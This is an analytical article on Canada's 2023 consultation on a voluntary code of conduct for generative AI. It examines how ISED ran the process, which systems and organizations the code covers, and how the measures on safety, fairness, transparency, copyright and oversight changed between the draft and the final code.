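# Canada's 2023 consultation on a code of practice for generative AI

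## How the consultation came about and how it was run

In August and September 2023, the Government of Canada consulted on a voluntary code of practice for generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of industrial policy, ran the consultation. On 27 September its minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced the resulting Voluntary Code of Conduct ("the code") for organizations that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. ISED meant the code to serve until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) came into force, but AIDA never became law.

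### AIDA and its missing definition

The government tabled AIDA in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AIDA was the AI part of Bill C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. The rest of the bill dealt with privacy, and the whole bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. ISED explained how AIDA would work in the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates to 13 March 2023.

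AIDA would have placed duties on businesses that build or run "high-impact systems". Before making such a system available, a business would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm to individuals and of biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, damage to property, or economic loss. Biased output meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. The minister would have enforced the law with the help of a new AI and Data Commissioner, and new criminal provisions would have covered reckless and malicious uses that cause serious harm.

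The bill defined a high-impact system as one that meets the criteria in the regulations, but there were no regulations, so nobody could tell from the bill which systems counted. In a March 2023 debate (reproduced on openparliament.ca), Green Party MP Elizabeth May complained of "a great deal of tautology". ISED's companion document listed factors that officials would weigh, such as the severity of the harm, the scale of use and whether people can opt out. It also gave four examples: systems that screen people for jobs or services, biometric identification, recommendation engines that influence behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety. A general-purpose chatbot does not fit neatly into any of them.

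The regulations would also have taken two years to come into effect after royal assent, the final step by which a bill becomes law, which meant 2025 at the earliest. ISED planned six months of consultation on the regulations, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more months before the rules took effect.

### Why ISED wanted something sooner

ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, traces the code to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It says the launch led to growing international concern about advanced generative systems, and that the government saw an urgent need for guardrails.

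Officials explained what they meant by generative AI in the consultation's discussion document, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), referred to below as the elements paper. They gave as examples ChatGPT and two image generators, Dall-E 2 and Midjourney. They considered the technology novel because it could generate new content in many forms and contexts. A single language system, for example, could translate, summarize, edit, answer questions and write code. They also thought that having so many uses, and being deployed to so many people, gave such a system a "distinct and potentially wide risk profile".

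In the paper, the government promised to make generative AI its first priority for regulation if AIDA passed. In the meantime, firms would adopt a code voluntarily. The government wanted the code to be strong enough to prevent harm and give people reason to trust the firms' products. It also hoped that firms that followed the code would "transition smoothly to compliance" once binding rules arrived. The paper proposed 13 measures under six headings, from safety to accountability, and invited comment on whether these were the right elements and whether they went far enough.

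There was also an international reason for the consultation. The elements paper cites the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of discussions among the G7 countries on the risks of generative AI, and eight voluntary commitments from large AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI*, an article for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, that seven firms had agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

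An ISED official later explained the code's origins to a House of Commons committee, in testimony carried by openparliament.ca. G7 digital ministers had met in Gunma, Japan, in the spring and recommended joint work on generative AI. The leaders' meeting in Hiroshima turned this into a formal request, which included possible work on a code of conduct. The United States then moved early with its company commitments. Canada wanted to contribute to the G7 talks and to have its own guardrails, since AIDA's regulations were still to come and some of the harms were already possible. On this account, the code was meant for Canada's negotiating partners as well as Canadian firms, and the G7 talks gave ISED a reason to hurry that had little to do with what Canadians might submit.

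### Six weeks in summer

ISED began consulting stakeholders on 4 August 2023 without announcing it. The public found out by accident, when Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, spotted a note about the consultation on "Consulting with Canadians", the government's website for listing consultations, and shared it on social media. The note gave 4 August as the start date and 14 September as the end date, according to VentureBeat, which drew on reporting by the National Post.

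Geist published his post on Friday 11 August. The next day Hemmadi published the contents of the elements paper, which officials had been sending to participants and which The Logic had obtained. By then ISED had held two roundtables, and two more were due at the end of the month.

In the department's first response, spokesperson Audrey Champoux told VentureBeat that officials were consulting dozens of experts in universities, companies and civil society groups but had no "open link to share" with the wider public. Champoux added that more information would follow soon. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament who led a multi-party caucus on emerging technology, was surprised that nobody had contacted the group. Champagne wrote on social media that the government had to take the time to hear from "industry experts and leaders", and Geist replied by asking the government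 to engage the broader public.

ISED put the elements paper online on 16 August, which some observers took as the start of the consultation. *Government of Canada launches consultation on code of practice for generative AI*, in the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's E-TIPS Newsletter, for example, dates the launch of a "public consultation" to that day. Anyone who first heard of it then had 29 days until the listed deadline of 14 September. The last roundtable took place a day after the deadline, on 15 September.

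Twelve days later, on 27 September, Champagne announced the code at All In, an AI conference in Montréal, and it took effect immediately. The Government of Canada promised a summary of the feedback "in the coming days" in its news release, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). Participants therefore had no official account of what others had argued until the text was settled. ISED's page on the consultation lists no revised draft between the elements paper and the final code.

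Twelve days is very little time to review seven roundtables and two dozen submissions, get a minister's office to approve a text and persuade companies to endorse it, so drafting must have started well before the last roundtable. That is not improper, and officials could have revised the draft as they went along. But comments from mid-September had much less chance of changing anything than comments from the first week, before Geist's post, when only the people ISED had approached knew about the consultation.

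### Who took part

According to *What We Heard*, the summary ISED published after the code, the department held seven roundtables between 10 August and 15 September, received 24 written submissions and consulted Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the minister. In all, it counted feedback from 92 groups and individuals. Hemmadi knew of four roundtables on 12 August. ISED may have planned the other three all along or added them once the consultation was in the news.

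The report ends with a list of participants. It has 85 entries, some of which cover joint submissions, and they sort roughly as follows.

| Type of participant | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and telecom firms | 25 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Telus |
| Academics listed by name | 15 | Michael Geist, Doina Precup, Teresa Scassa |
| Banks, insurers, other financial firms and their associations | 10 | BMO, Mastercard, Sun Life |
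| Law firms and legal advisers | 6 | DLA Piper, Osler |
| Civil society groups and think tanks | 6 | AI Governance and Safety Canada, Montreal AI Ethics Institute |
| Creators and performing arts bodies | 5 | ACTRA (the performers' union), Screen Composers Guild of Canada |
| Others | 18 | Canadian Chamber of Commerce, Office of the Privacy Commissioner, Vector Institute |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls, but moving a few entries would not change the overall pattern. Ten of the 18 "others" are business associations, investors or ordinary companies. Together with the technology, financial and legal entries, they bring the commercial total to 51 of 85, or 60 per cent. Civil society groups and think tanks make up 7 per cent. The list includes no consumer organizations, civil liberties associations or Indigenous organizations. Unaffiliated members of the public share a single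 entry, which represents three written submissions.

Google, one of the companies that had told The Logic they would participate, is also missing. So are Meta and OpenAI, whose products were a large part of the reason for having a code.

The list of names is weak evidence of influence, because ISED did not separate the people who sat at a roundtable from those who sent in a document, and it did not attribute views to anyone in the summary. In a written question of 20 November 2023, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2023), Rempel Garner asked the government for the name of each organization consulted, the date and outcome of each session, and the total cost.

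### How public the consultation was

ISED has since described the consultation as public without qualification. Officials wrote in the summary that "the consultation was open to the public" and that "public consultations" began in early August. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct on Advanced Generative AI Systems* also calls the consultation public, gives the same start date, and mentions bilateral meetings for stakeholders who requested them.

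A consultation should count as public if the government announces that it wants views, lets anyone respond without an invitation, and gives people the relevant document and enough time to read and answer it. A stricter standard would also require officials to publish what they heard before they decide.

For its first twelve days, ISED's consultation met no part of this standard. The department made no announcement and sent the document only to people it had chosen, and a spokesperson said explicitly that there was no open link. After 16 August the consultation met the standard in part, because anyone could read the paper and write in, and a few unaffiliated people did. The roundtables were still a forum for stakeholders "with expertise and experience", as ISED wrote on its consultation page. The consultation never met the stricter standard, because the summary came after the code. It is most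 fairly described as a targeted consultation that opened to written comments partway through, after a leak, so ISED's claim is true only of the second half.

A few weeks later, the same department took a different approach to consulting on generative AI and copyright. The Government of Canada (2023) announced that consultation on 12 October 2023 with a news release, an online route for comments and a deadline of 4 December. People had more than seven weeks to respond after the public announcement, and there were also roundtables. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who also took part in the 2023 consultation, made a similar distinction about a later one. Her *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* separates the advice of a hand-picked task force from the "more conventional" part, in which people who are not insiders may contribute. The open part drew 64,600 responses to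 26 questions, according to Geist (2026). The code for developers is a much narrower subject than the AI strategy and would never have attracted that many responses, but its three unaffiliated submissions suggest that hardly anyone outside the field knew they could write.

### Whether the process favoured industry

Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, and Natasha Tusikov, a criminologist at York University, sharply criticised the process while it was still under way. Their August 2023 article in The Conversation, *The Canadian government's poor track record on public consultations undermines its ability to regulate new technologies*, starts from the idea that open debate lets a government test its ideas and build agreement around them. With generative AI, people did not agree even on what the technology was. Some engineers believed they had created a new form of intelligence,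 while critics saw an error-prone autocomplete. When people disagree that much, the choice of whom to invite largely determines which problem gets solved.

Haggart and Tusikov argued that a short, unpublicized summer consultation is "almost guaranteed" to engage only well-funded industry groups, since few others can respond at such short notice. They also objected that the government had proposed voluntary regulation before asking the public about the benefits and dangers of generative AI. They saw this as a government habit, citing a July 2021 paper on online harms that presented Canadians with a legislative agenda instead of options. They preferred the way Brazil had prepared its 2014 Internet Bill of Rights, defining the problem first and leaving specific policies for later.

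The first charge turned out to be too strong. Fifteen named academics took part, including Geist and Scassa, along with composers, theatres and two groups that campaign on AI safety. Haggart and Tusikov were writing about an invitation-only process, which ISED loosened at about the time they published. But the participant list shows the tilt they predicted, and officials have not really disputed it. The official who testified to the committee said the discussions had involved particularly those deploying generative AI "within their private sector and commercial context". In the 2024 briefing note, staff credited the code to "close collaboration with industry and other stakeholders". Some tilt is to be expected when the document under discussion is a set of promises for companies to make. Yet even the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development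 Canada (ISED)* asked for a continual and meaningful process with "fair timelines".

The second charge holds up better. Officials wrote in the elements paper that they were putting its contents forward "for consideration and validation", and they asked what the code should contain, but not whether a voluntary code was the right instrument. Some participants raised that question anyway, and ISED recorded their scepticism in the summary but kept the instrument. The department's best reply is that the larger choice, binding law, was already before Parliament in the form of AIDA, and that a stopgap does not need a national debate. That reply is less persuasive because AIDA had not had such a debate either. The government cited its "extensive" engagement over AIDA to justify the elements, yet Geist (2023) had objected that April that the bill "never received a full public consultation".

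Baldridge and Sandhu observed in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI* that Canada consulted a wide range of stakeholders from different sectors before settling its text, while the United States had mainly dealt with leading AI companies. They are policy researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which had a representative among the participants, but the rest of their article is critical of the code, so the observation is unlikely to be flattery. Still, the comparison is a weak test of ISED's consultation, because the White House was collecting pledges from seven firms and had little need to ask anyone else. ISED was writing a standard for any Canadian company that built or ran generative AI systems, and it hoped to carry the results into regulation.

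## Which systems and which organizations the code should cover

Any company considering adopting the code had to know whether the code covered its systems and, if so, which measures it was responsible for. The Government of Canada's elements paper did not define which systems counted as generative AI, and it divided the measures among "developers, deployers, and operators" without defining these roles.

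### What kind of system

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* that it could hardly judge the measures without knowing which systems they would cover. Other participants told ISED that "generative AI" was too broad a category for managing risk, since it includes software that corrects spelling and grammar, but they disagreed about what to use instead.

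Some wanted the code to cover all AI because its principles were relevant to all of it, which is largely true. Checking training data, testing for bias and recording incidents make as much sense for a system that scores loan applications, and only the measure on detecting generated content is specific to generative AI. But the government already had AIDA before Parliament for other kinds of AI. IAB Canada (2023), the trade association for digital advertising, wanted the code to deal with the risks particular to generative AI, such as fraud, misinformation and intellectual property, so that it would not duplicate AIDA.

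Others wanted to limit the code to "frontier systems", which ISED took to mean systems more capable than the general-purpose systems of the time. This would have aligned Canada with the United States, and some participants also worried about security threats from future systems. However, under ISED's definition, the code would not have applied to any product then on the market, including ChatGPT, which had prompted the consultation.

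The Chamber wanted to concentrate on higher-risk applications, since the risks of generative AI depend on what people use it for. Participants who agreed gave health care and sensitive decisions as examples, and several wanted a risk-based approach like AIDA's, so that the code would not recommend the same practices for every system. But a company that builds a general-purpose model does not know all its uses, as the Chamber noted elsewhere in its submission. A scope based on use would exempt that company until a customer chose a risky application. It would also miss much fraud and impersonation, where no legitimate business chose the use.

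Some participants also supported covering only systems open to the public. Anyone can ask ChatGPT for anything, while a system inside a company has a limited set of users and uses. This position would have suited the banks and enterprise software firms that took part, although ISED did not record who held it. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, made the same argument in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024), objecting that AIDA's duties for general-purpose systems took no account of whether a system served businesses or consumers. But an internal system can still do harm, for instance by ranking job applicants unfairly.

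ISED drew on several of these positions. Its *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) applies to generative AI systems "with general-purpose capabilities". ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* describes these as systems that can be adapted to many uses, including ones they were not specifically trained for, and lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples.

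If a system is also available for public use, its developer takes on four more measures: third-party audits before release, a way to detect the system's output, published information on its capabilities, and published information on its training data. Its manager takes on one more, a cybersecurity assessment. The code therefore still covers internal systems, but with fewer obligations. ISED accepted that a corporate knowledge tool or a customer service bot generally carries a narrower range of risks, but still wanted firms to take some steps. Hodgett, Ip and Safnuk (2023), in *ISED’s Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, a note from the law firm Osler, described this tier as a change from the draft. They still expected "significant discussions" about the code's scope and about who counted as a developer or a manager.

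General-purpose capability is a workable test for ChatGPT but a poor one for some of the harms that worried ISED. In the code's introduction, officials warned about systems that can impersonate real people's voices. A program that only clones voices can do this, but it isn't general-purpose. It also doesn't fit the FAQ's exclusion, which is for specific, *low-risk* functions. Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, still signed the code.

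The code is also unclear about what counts as public use. ISED wrote "made widely available for use" in the introduction and "available for public use" in the table of measures. A model that thousands of businesses buy is widely available, but the public cannot use it directly. If one of those businesses builds a public chatbot on it, the code does not specify whether the extra measures apply to the model's developer.

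Two months later, ISED carried the concept over to AIDA. In amendments for a House of Commons committee, ISED (2023) defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields, including fields nobody considered during its development. The definition did not require the system to be generative. Cohere called the definition "overly broad".

### Developers, deployers and operators

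It was easy enough to guess what a developer was, but the other roles were harder. The elements paper assigned two measures to developers alone (curating datasets and testing) and one to operators alone (making clear that an AI system is not a human). Every measure for deployers also applied to developers, operators or both, so readers couldn't tell even from the list of duties what only a deployer did.

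AIDA's companion document lists the activities the Government of Canada planned to regulate: designing a system, developing it, making it available for use and managing its operations. It describes making a system available as "deployment", so a deployer may have been the company that releases a system, and an operator the company that runs it from day to day. For Cohere, however, a deployer is the customer who uses somebody else's model.

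Participants told ISED that they could not tell deployers from operators. They also asked whether "operator" included end users. Operators had eight measures to carry out, so if the term included end users, anyone who used ChatGPT would have had to arrange audits, set up ways to report harm and reduce biased output. ISED almost certainly did not intend this, but the elements paper did not rule it out.

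The Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked ISED to define each role and its activities. It argued that this would show which organization was best placed to identify and reduce a given risk, and would help companies that have more than one role. IAB Canada wanted definitions consistent with AIDA's. It also suggested adding "content creators" as a role, arguing that their upstream work affects everyone else's responsibilities.

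ISED left out content creators but followed most of the other advice. It merged deployers and operators into a single role, the manager, and defined developers and managers by their activities in two footnotes to the code. Development includes choosing methods, collecting and processing datasets, building the model and testing it. Managing a system's operations includes putting it into operation, controlling its operating parameters, controlling access and monitoring it. The footnote on managing is close to the wording of the companion document. Someone who only uses a chatbot does none of these activities, so the definitions resolved the concern about end users.

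The original text referred to "firms" that develop or manage systems. The current page (ISED, 2023) uses "organizations" instead, which better suits signatories such as CNIB, a charity for blind people, and the body that regulates real estate brokers in Quebec.

### How the burden moved

The division of responsibilities changed much more than the list of roles, in which two were merged. The table gives the number of measures for each role in the two documents.

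| Role | Elements paper (13 measures) | Code, any advanced system (18 measures) | Code, system available for public use (18 measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Deployer | 10 | – | – |
| Operator | 8 | – | – |
| Deployer and operator combined; manager in the code | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| One organization in every role | 13 | 14 | 18 |

In the elements paper, 11 of the 13 measures could have applied to a company that ran a system without building it. The code calls such a company a manager, and 5 of its 18 measures apply to managers, or 6 if the public can use the system. This count is crude because it gives a labelling notice the same weight as a third-party audit, and because ISED split some measures in two. But the drop for managers is too large for these problems to explain.

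For example, managers no longer have any measure on bias. They have to assess the harms they can reasonably foresee, but the separate measure on reducing those harms applies only to developers. Managers address risks through general risk management, and by informing the developer or restricting use when monitoring reveals a problem.

There is a good case for dividing the measures between developers and managers. Participants had doubted whether every actor could realistically carry out every measure, and a firm that buys a model cannot curate data that someone else collected. ISED also meant the two roles to work together. The ISED FAQ uses the example of a system that gives inaccurate health advice. The manager should notice the problem, adjust its own safeguards if it can, and report the incident if the developer may need to step in. The developer then tracks such reports and updates the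 system.

In 2024, Cohere argued against the same division of labour in AIDA. It said that customers are usually better able to foresee the risks because they control how and where people use the system. It also cited research in which bias measured in a model did not reliably predict bias in the applications built on it. Cohere had an obvious interest in moving obligations to its customers, but if the research is right, the code should not leave bias testing to developers alone.

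Kang (2025), in *ISED Launches AI Risk Management Guide Based on Voluntary Code*, found a more practical weakness, which is that managers can hold developers to their side of the code only through contracts, and these are often hard to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had not signed the code as of 9 March 2025, so a Canadian signatory that ran one of their models was the only party with any commitment under the code, and it had none on bias. Baldridge and Sandhu were more concerned that industry was mainly responsible for testing and auditing, which they thought could lead to regulatory capture if left unclarified.

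### Three examples

The elements paper listed "suggesting edits or revisions to text" among the things a generative system can do. Read literally, it required a company that builds and sells a grammar checker to follow all 13 measures, including independent audits and a free tool for detecting the checker's corrections. The company has no obligations under the code, since ISED's FAQ puts grammar correction outside the scope as a specific, low-risk function. Firms can still adopt some of the measures if they want more assurance. The company would lose the exemption if it added a chat window that answered any question.

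A bank that runs an internal assistant on another firm's model would have had 8, 10 or 11 measures under the elements paper, depending on whether it was an operator, a deployer or both. Under the code, it is a manager with five measures: it must have a risk management framework, share what it learns with other firms, assess possible harms, monitor the system, and label the assistant as AI if staff could mistake it for a person. The case is realistic, since CIBC, one of Canada's largest banks, signed the code in March 2025, and an executive quoted in the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) said it was using generative AI tools "across our bank".

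If the bank fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the bank's own data, it is also doing development work. The code's footnotes do not mention fine-tuning, but it involves collecting and processing data and testing the result, all of which count as development. The companion document includes training a system on datasets and modifying its parameters under development, and in its worked example, a firm that trains a university's published model on the firm's own data takes on a developer's duties. ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* also places fine-tuning in the development stage, and notes that a system can have several developers and that one entity can be both developer and manager.

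The bank is therefore best seen as a developer of the modified system, which raises its total from 5 measures to 14. That is a steep increase if the modification is small, but the code sets no minimum size for a change that makes an organization a developer. ISED's proposed AIDA amendments would have passed responsibility to whoever controlled a change only if the change was substantial enough to alter how the system met its obligations. A sensible bank would probably read the code in the same way, taking responsibility for its own changes and leaving the supplier responsible for the original training data. If the bank only connected the model to its internal documents or adjusted the settings, it would remain a manager.

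The third company builds a chatbot and runs it for the public. It is both a developer and a manager, so dividing the measures by role does not exempt it from any of them. All 18 apply, compared with all 13 in the elements paper. If it offered the chatbot only to its own staff, 14 measures would apply, and it could skip the outside audits, the detection tool and the two kinds of published information.

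### The guide for managers

ISED published the implementation guide on 6 March 2025, two months after AIDA died. ISED described managers in the guide as organizations that operate an AI system to provide a product or service, whether to clients or for their own purposes. Its example of an internal purpose was sorting job applicants' résumés, which does not require generative AI. Officials also wrote that organizations could use the guide for "systems that are not generative", so participants who had wanted a code for all AI in 2023 got part of what they had asked for, as optional advice to managers.

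In the guide, ISED also suggests that managers do some of the work that the code had removed from their duties. The guide has no section on fairness, because the code has no fairness measures for managers. But ISED suggests that they ask suppliers for the results of bias tests across diverse populations and monitor how a system performs for different demographic groups. It also suggests adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), which the code requires only of developers.

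## The measures proposed and the measures adopted

The table pairs each of the 13 measures in the elements paper with its closest counterpart among the code's 18. "Dev" stands for developers, "Dep" for deployers, "Op" for operators and "Mgr" for managers. An asterisk marks measures that apply only to systems available for public use.

| Heading | Elements paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Identify and prevent malicious use (Dev, Dep) | Assess foreseeable harms, including from misuse (Dev, Mgr) |
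| | Identify and prevent harmful inappropriate use (all) | Reduce the risks of harm (Dev) |
| | – | Give downstream firms guidance on use (Dev) |
| Fairness and equity | Assess and curate datasets (Dev) | Assess and curate datasets (Dev) |
| | Assess and reduce biased output (all) | Test for and reduce biased output before release (Dev) |
| Transparency | Offer a free way to detect the system's output (Dev, Dep) | The same, starting with audio-visual content (Dev*) |
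| | Explain the development process, the provenance of training data and the steps taken on risks (Dev, Dep) | Describe the types of training data and the steps taken on risks (Dev*) |
| | Label systems that could pass for human (Op) | The same (Mgr) |
| | – | Publish capabilities and limitations (Dev*) |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Provide human oversight (Dep, Op) | Monitor for harmful uses and impacts (Mgr) |
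| | Set up ways to report harm, and update routinely (all) | Keep an incident database, and update as needed (Dev) |
| Validity and robustness | Test widely, including adversarial testing (Dev) | Test widely (Dev) |
| | (part of the measure above) | Do adversarial testing (Dev) |
| | Take cybersecurity measures (all) | Assess and reduce cybersecurity risks (Dev, Mgr*) |
| | – | Measure performance against recognized standards (Dev) |
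| Accountability | Multiple lines of defence, such as internal and independent audits before and after launch (all) | Multiple lines of defence, including third-party audits before release (Dev*) |
| | Staff policies, procedures and training (all) | A risk management framework, including staff policies, procedures and training (Dev, Mgr) |
| | – | Share risk information with firms in complementary roles (Dev, Mgr) |

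Only three of the five extra measures are new: guidance for downstream firms, information sharing, and benchmarking, which means running standard tests to compare a model's results with those of others. The other two were already in the Government of Canada's elements paper. ISED separated adversarial testing from other testing, and it made a separate measure of telling users what a system can and cannot do, which the paper had given as an example of how to prevent inappropriate use.

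A list of changes that Baldridge and Sandhu drew up for the Schwartz Reisman Institute gives a different impression, with 13 measures added, eight removed and five preserved. Some entries are wrong. They count red-teaming as new, but the elements paper already gave it as an example of adversarial testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Baldridge and Sandhu also count staff policies and training as removed, although these are in the code's first measure. ISED did drop the part they quote, about clearly defined roles and responsibilities. They list the lines of defence and the detection method as preserved, but ISED narrowed both a great deal. Their remark that ISED had "not significantly revised" the draft is fair for the topics covered, but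 much less so for what each company has to do.

ISED's reasons for the changes are harder to determine. Hodgett and colleagues hoped the summary of feedback would explain some of the reasoning, but in the What We Heard report, ISED listed opinions without stating which it had accepted or which comments had led to which changes. On its consultation page, ISED states only that the consultations "have led to" the code. A similarity between a comment and a change is therefore only suggestive evidence that the comment prompted the change, though in a couple of cases the wording is close enough to make coincidence unlikely.

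### Safety

Under this heading, companies work out in advance how a system could hurt people and take steps to stop it. The Government of Canada originally divided the work by type of misuse. Developers and deployers would take steps to prevent malicious use, such as impersonating real people or sending targeted scam messages. Companies in all three roles would do the same for "harmful inappropriate use", such as relying on a language model for medical or legal advice.

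Read literally, the proposal asked a lot of developers, who can't stop people from asking a chatbot about a rash or a lease without making it much less useful. Many such questions are also harmless. ISED reorganized the measures by stage, so that companies first assess the foreseeable harms and developers then reduce them with "proportionate" measures. It also dropped the example of medical and legal advice. The FAQ's example of *inaccurate* health advice is a better target for prevention.

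The word "proportionate" appears in three of the code's measures and nowhere in the elements paper. It fits the risk-based approach that some participants had asked for, and it means a small project does not need a large compliance staff. But it also leaves each company to judge how much it must do to comply.

The new measure on guidance requires developers to tell the firms that build on or run their systems how to use those systems properly and what the developers have already done about the risks. Some participants had wanted transparency to focus on this information. The measure may be the most useful of the three additions, because managers depend on developers for much of what they know about a model and because it applies even to systems the public cannot use.

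### Fairness and equity

Systems trained on huge datasets may repeat stereotypes or treat some groups worse than others. To address this, the elements paper proposed that developers curate their datasets "to avoid low-quality data and non-representative datasets/biases". Participants told ISED that "avoid" and "non-representative" could be unclear. This was a reasonable complaint, because a dataset can only be representative of a particular population, and a general-purpose system has no single population to match.

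ISED dropped both words, and the measure is now for developers to curate datasets "to manage data quality and potential biases". Of all the changes, this one most closely matches a comment. The new wording is hardly clearer, and a company could claim to manage a bias just by documenting it. Baldridge and Sandhu objected that without a standard for data quality, companies would interpret the measure differently.

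ISED also removed fine-tuning as its example of how to reduce biased output. Some participants had warned that fine-tuning could increase bias, depending on how a company does it. Further training on an unbalanced set of examples can indeed make a model more biased. ISED kept several other examples from the elements paper, so the objection probably contributed to this removal.

Several roundtable participants stressed that companies must assess bias throughout a system's life and not only in the training data. ISED went against this advice on timing. Testing a system's output catches bias from sources other than the training data, but the code places that testing "prior to release", a limit that was not in the elements paper. Neither fairness measure applies after launch, when a company can see how the system treats real people, though managers may still notice biased results through general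 monitoring. ISED also did not take up a suggestion that companies set up ethics boards.

### Transparency

Transparency covers whether people can recognize AI output, whether they know they are dealing with an AI system, and what they can find out about how a company built the system.

The elements paper proposed that developers and deployers offer a method for detecting anything their systems generated. Its example was watermarking, which hides a signal in the content, for instance by slightly altering an image's pixels, that a detection tool can find later. The code requires such a method only from developers of public systems, and they can start with audio-visual content. The What We Heard report contains no comment on detection, so either the idea came from somewhere else or ISED left the comment out.

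Putting audio-visual content first made technical sense because text offers fewer places to hide a signal, and rewording can remove it. ISED's 2026 discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* still described text watermarks as "brittle and easy to remove". The restriction to public systems is harder to defend, since a company can use an internal system to make a video that millions of people watch.

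The measure on labelling AI systems that could be mistaken for humans barely changed. Baldridge and Sandhu thought ISED should also have let people opt out once they knew they were dealing with AI. That would have been a much bigger commitment, because many companies would have needed staff on hand for everyone who opted out.

ISED weakened its proposal most on training data. The elements paper called for a "meaningful explanation" of how a company developed its system, including the provenance of the training data, which would mean identifying the websites and publishers it came from. The code requires only a description of the types of data, so a developer could comply by listing "public web pages, licensed news articles and computer code". Baldridge and Sandhu described the change as the loss of "meaningful explainability", but that term usually refers to explaining why a system produced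 a particular output, which the elements paper had not required either.

Participants disagreed about how much companies should disclose about their AI systems. Some said that academics and other third parties needed information on data and design to identify risks to the public. They wanted companies to disclose their datasets and training methods, and to give a limited group of vetted researchers details of how the systems worked. Others worried that disclosure would give away intellectual property or expose them to litigation. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked for a balance between transparency and confidentiality, warning that some disclosures could help bad actors or conflict with privacy law.

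Competition is a better reason for secrecy than the risk of litigation. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its list of sources private because competitors can learn something from it. Disclosure creates a risk of litigation mainly by letting people discover that a company used their work. Some of the resulting lawsuits would be baseless, but a code meant to build trust should not protect companies from the well-founded ones.

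Access for vetted researchers would have addressed much of the concern about confidentiality. ISED did not adopt it, and signatories promise only in general terms to collaborate with researchers. Yet one of the code's stated outcomes is that companies publish enough for experts "to evaluate whether risks have been adequately addressed", and a list of data types does little to help experts do that. In its 2025 guide, ISED suggests that managers require vendors to be open about their training data sources, which is more than developers promise under the code. Detailed disclosure was still rare in 2026, when ISED consulted on the question again.

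### Copyright and the music creators

The Songwriters Association of Canada's *Submission in response to* (2023), filed on 14 September with two other associations of composers and songwriters, supported both the detection method and the disclosure of provenance. The three associations also wanted developers to obtain consent from the music creators and performers whose work they used as training data, and to credit and compensate them. Developers would keep records of who wrote, performed and owned the works they used, and put identifying information in the metadata of the music their systems produced.

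The groups expected developers to object that this was too burdensome, and pointed out that the music business already has blanket licences, which cover many works at once, and digital fingerprinting, which tracks uses so that the right people get credit and payment.

The groups compared generative AI to a musician who splices together pieces of other people's recordings and needs the owners' consent. The comparison describes the technology poorly, because a model usually generates output from patterns it has learned rather than by joining stored recordings, although it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. But the groups' case does not depend on the comparison. A developer normally has to copy recordings to train a model, and the groups could object to that copying whatever the output sounds like.

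The associations also objected to two words in the elements paper. They argued that "training" suggests a machine has artistic talent to develop, and that "novel" suggests its output is an original work. They feared that companies would cite this language to ISED in later discussions of who owns AI-generated music. ISED kept "training" in the code but dropped "novel" from the introduction, which now refers to systems "capable of generating content". Nobody outside the department can tell whether the songwriters' objection led to the change.

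The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (2023), which represents about fifty cultural organizations, agreed that developers usually use protected works without "consent, credit or compensation". It did not argue the point at length because it understood the consultation to be mainly about national security, a subject the elements paper does not mention. The Coalition said that, to its knowledge, ISED had not invited anyone from the cultural sector to the directed consultations, and asked for a separate round on culture.

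The code includes none of the creators' demands. Participants had suggested widening its scope to privacy, copyright and environmental sustainability. ISED mentions privacy and environmental sustainability in the introduction, but does not mention copyright anywhere in the code. Opponents of a wider scope had argued that existing laws, such as the Copyright Act, already covered these subjects and that extra guidance would cause confusion. ISED's guide for managers similarly lists copyright among the laws that already apply to AI.

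The government had some reason to leave copyright out of the code. A voluntary code cannot settle what copyright law requires, and the government opened a consultation on that subject two weeks later. Few developers would have promised to pay for works before they knew whether they had to. But copyright holders can enforce their rights only if they know that somebody has used their work, and ISED had just removed the measure most likely to help them find out. Baldridge and Sandhu also criticized the omission of copyrighted training material, which they expected to lead to disputes like those already under way in other countries.

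### Human oversight and monitoring

The code keeps the heading on human oversight but replaces the measure under it. The elements paper proposed that deployers and operators provide oversight suited to the scale of deployment, how they made the system available, and its users. Under the code, managers monitor the system for harmful uses or impacts, partly through feedback from third parties. The What We Heard report contains no comment asking for this change either.

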